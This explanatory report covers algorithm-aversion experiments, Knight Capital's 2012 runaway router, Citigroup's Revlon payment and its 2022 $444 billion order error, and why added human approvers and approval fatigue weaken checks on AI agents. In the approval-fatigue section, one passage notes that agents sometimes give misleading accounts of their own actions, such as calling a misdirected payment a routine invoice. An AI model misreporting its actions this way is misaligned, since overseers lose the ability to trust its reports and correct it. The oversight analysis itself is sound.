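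The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was above 3 among people who hadn't seen its results and about 2.5 among those who had. People's confidence in themselves hardly changed after they saw their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform them, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it.

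Bank customers have not turned against fraud screening, even though they see its false alarms and rarely see the frauds it stops. Their situation differs from the one in the experiments because they can't choose to screen their own payments instead, and a false alarm usually takes only a minute of their time. A misdirected £400,000 payment would be much more memorable than a false alarm.

Later experiments suggest that the damage to trust isn't always permanent. Filiz (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, asked people to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help from a computer that was right 70% of the time. They saw the result after every round and earned money for correct predictions. Aversion to the algorithm fell significantly as they learned how poor their own guesses were. Most customers will never have nearly that much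 evidence about large payments. Someone who buys two houses in a lifetime, for example, can't learn from experience how often software gets a completion payment wrong.

Describing an algorithm differently can also help. In five experiments with 1,167 participants on financial or healthcare tasks, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more when it was labelled as one that learns. This makes sense if people think that a machine, unlike a person, will repeat its mistakes. But a bank could easily put such a label on software that barely improves.

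### The alternative to the software

In other settings people prefer algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was within a pound of the truth. Some believed it came from other people and some from an algorithm. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards it:

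weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they fully adopted it. The average was 0.30 for advice from people and 0.45 for advice from an algorithm. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 149 if the advice came from people and to 152 if it came from an algorithm. The preference for algorithms also held for predictions about hit songs and romantic attraction, although the academic researchers whom the team asked to predict the results expected the opposite.

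The preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security experts, who took less of the advice and made less accurate forecasts as a result. Participants could ignore the advice, as in the FCA's version that only makes suggestions, so the results provide little evidence about handing over the decision itself.

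A laboratory experiment at the University of Mannheim tested delegation with money at stake. In each session, the student who scored best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became a fund manager. The other students chose ten times whether this person or an algorithm would invest for them. The investments were a bond that always paid €3 and a share that paid either €5 or €1. With equal fees, 56% chose the algorithm at first. This figure fell to 44% midway through, perhaps because people were disappointed by the algorithm's mistakes, and then recovered to 63%. The investors responded about as strongly to the fund manager's results as to the algorithm's, so there was no sign that they judged the algorithm more harshly. When the fees differed, more than 80% chose the cheaper option.

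The sums were small, with investors taking home less than €17 on average. The experiment also differed from the surveys in that someone else was going to manage the money in any case, and the students only had to decide who. People seem more reluctant to use an algorithm when they can make the decision themselves. Filiz (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, found that people making investment decisions consulted a robo-adviser only about 40% of the time, even when deciding on behalf of others.

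The FCA's respondents were mostly comparing AI with doing the job themselves, and 42% said one of the main barriers to using it was that they could manage without outside help. A house buyer, however, already relies on a cashier and a partner at a law firm to handle the £400,000, so software at the firm would replace the work of the cashier and partner rather than the buyer's. The Mannheim results suggest that people might accept this more readily than the surveys imply, especially if it reduced the fee.

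Averaged over many experiments, people's preference for humans over AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation against AI. If one person rated a human and another rated AI for the same job, the human would get the better rating roughly 56% of the time. Results vary widely with the task and how the experiment is run.

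A separate analysis of more than 160 studies, described by MIT Sloan, may explain some of these differences. It found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't need tailoring to the individual. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions are necessary. Fraud detection seems to meet both, while personal financial advice fails the second for many people. Watching a bank balance for an unpaid bill needs little tailoring, and a computer should be good at it, yet only 24% of people in the FCA's survey wanted the service. The two conditions don't obviously cover worries about who can see the account.

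### A little control goes a long way

Giving people some control makes them much more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict the test results of 20 American high-school students, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model, but knew it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was used by 32% of people when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

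The researchers then reduced how far people could adjust the model's predictions, to see when the effect would disappear. In an experiment with 816 people, 47% used the model when they couldn't change its predictions. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% used it. The two-percentile limit increased use almost as much as the ten-percentile limit, although two percentiles can hardly correct a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. Most people who could adjust the predictions didn't use the full amount allowed.

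Participants who could adjust the model made better predictions, mainly because more of them used it and not because of their adjustments. Too much freedom could undo this benefit. In another experiment, people who could overrule half of the model's predictions by any amount did no better than people who couldn't change any, although far more of them used the model. Limited control helped because it led people to rely on a good model, and it would presumably make them just as comfortable with a bad one.

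*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and Lorenz, 2021) found that letting people modify an algorithm's output reduced aversion more than letting them influence its input. Customers control the output when they approve each payment, and the input when they set a mandate. This fits the FCA's finding that 30% would use AI that asks permission, compared with 20% who would use AI that follows preset rules.

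People also behave this way when making decisions, not just when answering a survey. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants competing in a market could adopt an algorithm to help set their prices. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the round and on what the algorithm was allowed to do. Adoption was consistently higher when the algorithm recommended a price than when it set the price itself. Adoption also declined over successive rounds, particularly when the algorithm had the final decision. So the order in which people read the FCA's three versions probably doesn't fully explain the fall in willingness across them.

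An approval button is therefore an effective way for a bank to attract customers, whether or not it prevents losses. A veto over a payment is much stronger than an adjustment of two percentiles, but only if the customer can tell a good payment from a bad one. Someone who sees "Pay £400,000 to Smith & Co Solicitors?" on a phone can check the name and the amount but, like the partner with the forged letter, can't tell whether a criminal supplied the account number.

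## Knight Capital in 2012: software that traded before people could stop it

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital made about 4 million unwanted trades in roughly 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. An approval button gives a customer time to look at a payment before it leaves, but nobody at Knight had time to look at the trades its software was making.

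The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### An old function on one server

Other brokers sent Knight orders from small investors, and a program called a router directed them to exchanges. If an investor wanted 1,000 shares and no exchange had that many on offer, the router could send out ten smaller orders for 100 each. The investor's order is called the parent order, and the smaller ones are called child orders. The router has to count the shares bought so that it stops sending child orders once the investor has all 1,000.

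Knight's router contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted executed shares to an earlier point in the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

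The router ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At 8:01 on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30, which referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff didn't generally read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. The word "disabled" didn't suggest anything urgent, though anyone who remembered Power Peg might have wondered why its name had appeared after nine years.

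### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the investors had their shares. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

Only 212 customer orders set off the faulty function, but the router traded 397 million shares in response, about 1.9 million for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 other stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

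At the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an internal account where Knight temporarily held trades that it couldn't match to a customer's order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which had no procedure for such an emergency and looked for the fault while the router went on trading.

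In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was understandable because the trouble had begun on the new code's first day of use. But the flag now started Power Peg on those servers too, and more customer orders set off the same runaway trading.

### What a faster stop might have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

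| Router stopped after | Trades already made | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $850,000 |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10.2 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The table simplifies by assuming that Knight lost money at an even rate. The failed repair probably made the later minutes worse than the earlier ones. Knight also had to get rid of the positions afterwards, and selling $10 million of shares without moving the price is much easier than selling $3.5 billion. An early stop would therefore probably have saved even more than the table implies.

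Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account. At the average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed that limit within the first second. The limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders, so the router kept sending them.

### The rule already in force

American regulators had anticipated this kind of accident. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders, worth $720 million at an average of 300 shares an order and $20 a share.

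The rule requires brokers' software to reject an order before it leaves the firm if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The software must also reject orders that look like mistakes, either because they seem to duplicate other orders or because of their price or size. For example, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 might accidentally enter an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

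One commenter on the draft rule wanted to count only completed trades towards the limits. The SEC insisted on counting orders as brokers enter them, because a fast system can build up a large exposure before anyone adds up the completed trades. But it let brokers count an order at less than its full value if a reasonable model showed that the order might never be filled.

The broker must also control these checks itself. Some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's identity with no checks, or had accepted the customer's assurance that it ran its own. The SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself" while the broker remained responsible for the trades. A broker may assign certain regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, but the first broker keeps its duties under the rule.

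Knight ran its own checks, and the SEC didn't accuse it of giving up control, but most of them were in the wrong place. Orders passed through several checks before reaching the router, but Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That comparison would have shown millions of orders going out to fill 212 customer orders. Knight also capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

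| What the rule required | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that exceed preset capital limits | No firm-wide limit that could block an order |
| Reject mistaken or duplicate orders | No adequate check between the router and the market |
| Maintain and document suitable controls | No adequate procedures for installing router code or handling emergencies, and an incomplete description of the controls |
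| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance each year | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, instead of one that its controls did comply |

The chief executive's certificate of the firm's compliance was faulty because of a drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed certificates supporting it, in a report with a similar error. None of the nine noticed that the wording was wrong or that the router lacked adequate checks.

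Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a disaster rehearsal in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system but didn't ask whether others could fail in similar ways. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their results went beyond set limits.

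Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the rule.

### European rules and the kill switch

The European Union's rules, which came after Knight's failure, are more specific about how to stop faulty software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they reach an exchange, much as the American rule does. It also requires a kill switch, which the American rule doesn't mention. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) considers this essential for cases where an algorithm doesn't behave as expected.

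Cancelling orders wouldn't have been enough at Knight. The completed trades would have remained in place, and the router, if left running, would have sent thousands of new orders within seconds. So a separate article requiring firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself matters just as much.

The European Commission requires a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The system needs a person only to restart trading, so the employee can take as long as necessary to find out what went wrong.

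The trader in charge of an algorithm must also monitor it as it trades, and so must risk staff who don't report to that trader. Their screens must show an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. At Knight's average pace, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in those five seconds.

A designated person must review any significant change to the trading systems before it happens. This might not have prevented Knight's accident, because a reviewer could have approved good code and a sensible installation plan, and the technician could still have missed the eighth server.

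These requirements remain in force, and supervisors are now trying to make firms apply them more consistently. In 2022 a trading error at Citigroup caused a brief crash in Nordic share prices, which led European supervisors to examine firms' pre-trade limits in 2024. They found that most firms had them, but practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore sets out what supervisors should expect from firms. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding, although the regulation it explains is binding.

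The briefing distinguishes between hard blocks, which traders can't override, and soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders mustn't get round them by splitting a large order into smaller ones. To prevent loops in the algorithm, ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which Knight's router did not do.

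These rules still apply when a trader must authorise orders before they go to the exchange. ESMA considers the trading algorithmic if a computer has chosen the price, timing or quantity, although some firms that require such approval may argue that it isn't. ESMA also recommends that firms consider their use of AI in their annual self-assessments, and warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

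After leaving the EU, Britain kept the European regulation, including the kill switch requirement, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Another law firm, CMS, reports that the FCA reviewed a group of trading firms and found that most understood their obligations but that compliance varied significantly.

### Would a person watching have been enough?

Knight already had humans on the loop. Senior staff saw the positions growing from the start, but the router still traded for 45 minutes. A supporter of this kind of supervision could fairly argue that Knight did it badly. Its monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. On busy days it also lagged and showed inaccurate figures. The technology team had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

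With better supervision, including an alert after five seconds and a working kill switch, someone might have stopped the router within a minute, limiting the loss to about $10 million. But that person would have had to act on very little information. The router handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and switching it off because of a false alarm would have left customers' orders waiting. Waiting another four minutes to make sure would have added about $41 million to the loss. Staff who had seen many false alarms would be especially likely to wait.

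A human on the loop would therefore not have sufficed without automatic limits. A limit that blocked orders at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second, before anyone had read an alert. It would sometimes have blocked legitimate trades too, but a person could then have investigated without the losses growing. A human in the loop could not have reviewed every trade at 1,500 trades a second.

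People had much more time before the market opened. A second technician could have compared the eight servers at any time in the days after the installation began, and staff had 89 minutes between the first email and when the market opened. The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the accident. Approving a software change takes a person minutes or hours, and one careful approval can cover millions of trades. Banks that supervise AI agents face a similar choice about where to use their employees' time.

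### The firm bore its own loss

Knight was accountable for the $460 million loss because American rules make a broker legally responsible for all trading under its identity. It couldn't blame the software or argue that nobody had authorised the trades. The investors behind the 212 orders got their trades, and Knight had to keep or sell everything its router had bought by mistake. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

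Knight was held less fully responsible for its effect on other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. This gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. The $12 million penalty went to the US Treasury, and the SEC didn't order Knight to compensate anyone who had paid too much. Most of those investors probably never learned why the price had moved.

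The prospect of paying for its own mistakes didn't give Knight enough incentive to prevent them. The firm had far more to lose from a faulty router than from any fine, yet it didn't ask a second technician to check eight servers.

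## Citigroup in 2020 and 2022: large errors that passed human checks

Knight might have avoided its loss if a second technician had checked the servers. At Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, three people checked a payment on 11 August 2020, and the bank still sent out $894 million it had meant to keep. Less than two years later, a trader at its London securities firm entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares instead of $58 million, then clicked past hundreds of warnings. In both cases the software followed the instructions it was given, but the staff misunderstood what those instructions would do.

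### How three people approved the Revlon payment

In 2016 the cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders, to be repaid by September 2023. Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, was the loan's administrative agent, so it collected money from Revlon and passed it on to the lenders. According to the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, Citibank's mistake followed an agreement by five lenders to swap their share of the loan for a share in a newer one. Revlon owed these five the interest that had built up by then. To simplify administration, it decided to pay every lender's interest on the same day, $7.8 million in all.

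Flexcube, the bank's loan software, had no straightforward way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, so that the software would pay everyone's interest. Staff then had to divert the principal, the $894 million that Revlon still owed, to a "wash account" inside the bank so that only the interest would go to the lenders.

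By default, Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank. To keep the principal in, an employee had to tick three boxes, labelled "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND", and enter the number of the wash account for each. The bank's manual explained this, but the employee who entered the transaction ticked only "PRINCIPAL". The mistake was easy to make, because someone redirecting the principal would naturally look for a box with that name, and the labels "FRONT" and "FUND" don't suggest that leaving those boxes blank would send $894 million out of the bank. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which reproduced the screen, notes that the user had clearly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account.

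Citibank added a third person to its maker-checker control and called this "six-eye" approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the final approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that selecting one box was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The maker finished at about 5.45pm and emailed the checker to say that the principal would go to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the transaction and gave the approver the same explanation. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

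When the checker went to release the transaction, a warning appeared: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." It gave no amount. The checker was expecting $7.8 million of interest to leave the bank, so the warning seemed normal, and he clicked "yes". About an hour later the maker sent him screenshots that listed both $7.8 million and $894 million as paid. The maker saw nothing wrong with them because he assumed the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

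The checker discovered the error the next morning, during his routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits. He understood Flexcube no better than he had the night before, but he was now checking where the money had gone instead of the instructions for sending it. The staff first suspected a technical fault, and the approver warned colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly". They did not establish until the afternoon that the error had happened because two boxes were left empty.

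### The lenders who kept the money

Citibank began asking for its money back at about 2.25pm on 12 August. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million.

The ten managers had a strong incentive to keep the money. Few investors expected Revlon to repay in full, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Returning the money would have left their clients with loans worth perhaps $100 million to $150 million in total, instead of $500 million in cash.

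New York law normally requires people to return money they receive by mistake. The managers relied on an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court had adopted the exception in 1991, in a case where a bank paid nearly $2 million to its client's creditor after the client had cancelled the instruction. The judges wanted recipients of wire transfers to be able to treat them as final, much as a house seller's solicitor relies on a CHAPS payment before releasing the keys.

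In February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the lenders could keep the money. Each had received exactly what Revlon owed it. He also thought it reasonable to believe that the payment was intentional, because a bank as sophisticated as Citibank was unlikely to make an unprecedented mistake of nearly $1 billion.

The appeals court overturned this judgment in September 2022. It held that the exception covers only money the creditor is already entitled to receive, and Revlon's loan wasn't due for another three years. It also held that the lenders had notice of the mistake. Furman had given great weight to the managers' honest and reasonable belief that the payment was genuine. The appeals court instead asked whether a prudent investor, with something to lose if the payment proved to be a mistake, would have made enquiries.

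The Second Circuit listed four warning signs. Citibank hadn't given the lenders the advance notice of early repayment that the contract required. Revlon seemed insolvent, by as much as $1.71 billion according to a complaint against it that most of the managers had authorised. It could have bought back much of the loan on the market for a fraction of the cost of repaying it. Four days earlier, it had made an offer to some of its other creditors so that it wouldn't have to repay this loan early.

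An administrator working for one manager was surprised to see a full repayment, because Citibank's notice had mentioned only interest. At another firm, an employee asked colleagues, "Could this be a mistake?", though she later testified that she meant the report of the payment, not the payment itself. None of the ten managers called Citibank, though a call would have answered the question. They could see better than Citibank's approvers that the payment made no sense, but they had no financial reason to point it out.

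By December 2022, all ten managers had agreed to return the money, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Citibank agreed to pass on certain interest and loan repayments to lenders who gave the money back, according to Banking Dive. Revlon had filed for bankruptcy in June, so those lenders once again held a claim on a company that couldn't pay its debts. Citibank had gone without about $500 million for more than two years and also had to pay for the litigation.

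Banks responded to the 2021 judgment by changing their contracts. The law firm Vinson & Elkins describes new clauses on erroneous payments, known as "Revlon blockers", which are meant to stop lenders from keeping money that an agent sends by mistake. These clauses reduce the loss from an error but don't make errors less likely. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Automation would have helped if it had let staff pay interest without entering the payment as a repayment of the loan, but a program that ticked the same single box for them would still have sent the money out.

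### A $58 million basket becomes $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the order screen had one field for the value of the basket in dollars and another for a quantity, measured in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket contained orders to sell 349 different shares, worth $444 billion in total.

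The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that was wrong. That field normally showed the basket's value, which the software calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index price. The price feed wasn't working that morning, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

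At 8.56am a pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them.

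One of those soft warnings applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, so it should have made the mistake obvious. But it was at the bottom of the list, and without the price data it displayed only that the total "cannot be found".

The hard blocks removed 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A final confirmation then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was nearly 3,400 times what the trader had meant to sell. This time the figure was correct and easy to see, but the trader still clicked "OK".

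| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders before they left the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the order | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

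Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The trading algorithm also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the whole day. It offered only small pieces of each order to the market and sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes.

The trader found the error almost by accident, after opening a separate system that measured the desk's risk at 9.07am to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The desk should have had an exposure of about $1.1 billion to rising prices, but it had a bet of $800 million on falling prices, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order screen, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9.10am.

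The staff who monitored trading missed the error. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and a colleague on another desk was covering. That desk received 284 alerts within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million, and didn't escalate any of them. While the order was trading, people on the desk phoned others in the firm and read newswires to find out why European shares were falling. A separate control team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

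An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Together, the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty had been a small fraction of its loss.

Both regulators focused more on the firm's controls than on the trader's typing error. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the error.

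The firm had also been warned more than once about problems with its alerts. In 2020 its auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. Later that year a trader on the same kind of desk closed a pop-up about a real problem with an order, and explained that traders often saw the pop-up because of trouble with market data and price limits. This is alert fatigue, in which people who see many unimportant alerts stop reading them, including the few that matter. The loss was minor, according to the PRA, and the pop-up still worked the same way 18 months later.

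### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The employee handling the payment and a second official assigned to check it both missed the error, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank, which reported a "near miss" to its regulators, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. Citigroup says it could not have executed a payment of that size. Even so, the case is poor evidence for human checking, since few errors could be easier to spot. The bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Citi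 accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion*.

### Why a third approver may add little

Adding another approver after an expensive mistake helps a bank less if the approvers tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose each approver misses 10% of errors, and what one person misses has no bearing on what the others miss. Two approvers would then both miss 1% of errors (10% of 10%), and three would miss 0.1%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases all the approvers share a misunderstanding that makes the error invisible to them, and that in the other 95% they work independently as before. With three approvers, the share of errors that gets through is:

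0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

These numbers are illustrative, because Citigroup's notices and court cases don't reveal how often its approvers miss errors.

| Approvers | Errors missed if approvers are independent | Errors missed if a shared misunderstanding defeats everyone in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

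If the approvers are independent, the third catches 90% of the errors that the first two miss. With the shared misunderstanding, the third catches only 14% of them, and no number of extra approvers can bring the share of errors missed below 5%. Reducing the misunderstanding would work better. If a clearer screen halved it to 2.5% of cases, two approvers would miss about 3.5% of errors, fewer than three or four would miss with the old screen.

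The conclusion doesn't depend on the higher miss rate in the second column of results, where a person working alone misses 14.5% of errors instead of 10%. If a single approver still misses 10% in total, and half of those misses come from the shared misunderstanding, three approvers together miss about 5.0%.

All three people who handled the Revlon payment held the same false belief about the boxes, so their checks had effectively no chance of catching the error. A fourth person with the same belief would have approved the payment too. The emails made the error even harder to catch, because each person received the transaction with an assurance that the principal was going to the wash account. They were then judging whether to agree with a colleague instead of working out what the software would do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar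 effect with AI, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Extra approvers are more useful against slips, because two people rarely make the same slip at the same time. The trader in 2022 sent the order without a second person's approval, and a colleague might well have questioned a sale of $196 billion. But a second person doesn't always catch the error, as the two people who missed the $81 trillion show. An approver may also take less care when someone else has checked the work or will check it later.

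In all three cases, the person who found the error was looking at different information from what the earlier checks had used. Citibank's checker found the Revlon payment by comparing credits with debits, the London trader saw the wrong exposure in the risk system, and the third employee in 2024 noticed the account balances. Two of these three people had missed the error earlier. This suggests that a bank gains more by giving its second reviewer different information than by choosing a more careful person to read the same screen.

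### Approval fatigue with AI agents

An AI agent may ask for permission many times during one task. Users end up approving one request after another to keep the agent working, and they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Users also have to supervise the agent while trying to do their own work. To judge a request properly, they would need to track the agent's plan, what it has already done and what might happen next, while it produces new material faster than anyone can read it.

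Suppose an agent at a bank makes 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, or ten hours in total. An employee with one hour to check them all has 18 seconds for each. The bank would record that a person approved every payment, but whoever set the workload had already decided that most would get no real review. These numbers are invented too, and there is little published evidence on how often people approve agents' requests without reading them. Much of the evidence comes from users' own accounts, which can show that attention lapses but not how many bad payments get through as a result.

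Experienced software developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that the agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Citibank's approver did much the same when he relied on an email describing the transaction instead of finding out what Flexcube would do with it. Relying on a description is riskier with an AI agent, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own actions. An agent could describe a payment as a routine invoice while sending it to the wrong company, and a person who read only the description would have no reason to object.

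Results from programming may not apply to payments. Developers can usually undo a bad change to their code, so approving quickly is often sensible. An employee about to send £400,000 by CHAPS has much more reason to stop and check. The trader who accepted a total of $196 billion also had good reason to check, but large sums were normal on that desk, and clicking through a pop-up was part of most working days. Whether people check probably depends more on how unusual a request seems to them than on how large it is.

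Fatigue may also get worse as the software improves. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. Someone who approves a reliable agent's payments may see errors so rarely that they no longer recognise one. If they have only ever approved the agent's entries, they may be less able to spot a strange completion payment than a cashier who has entered hundreds by hand.

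### Checks that people can't click through

To counter fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers slow users down at important moments and help them regain a clear understanding of what the agent is doing. They also propose that employers rotate the people who supervise agents, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their skills. These proposals are based on earlier research into automation, and nobody has yet shown how many bad payments they would stop. Slowing people down at every request could backfire by adding to the workload that causes the fatigue.

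Citigroup's errors can serve as a rough test of other designs, such as independent re-entry. In this design, a second person enters the transaction from the original instruction without seeing the first entry, and software compares the two. This takes more work than pressing an approval button, but nobody can do it without reading the instruction. It would probably have caught the trader's error in 2022, since a second person was unlikely to put 58 million in the wrong field as well. The Revlon error would probably still have gone through, because a second employee with the same belief about Flexcube would have ticked the same single box and the software would have found no difference between the entries.

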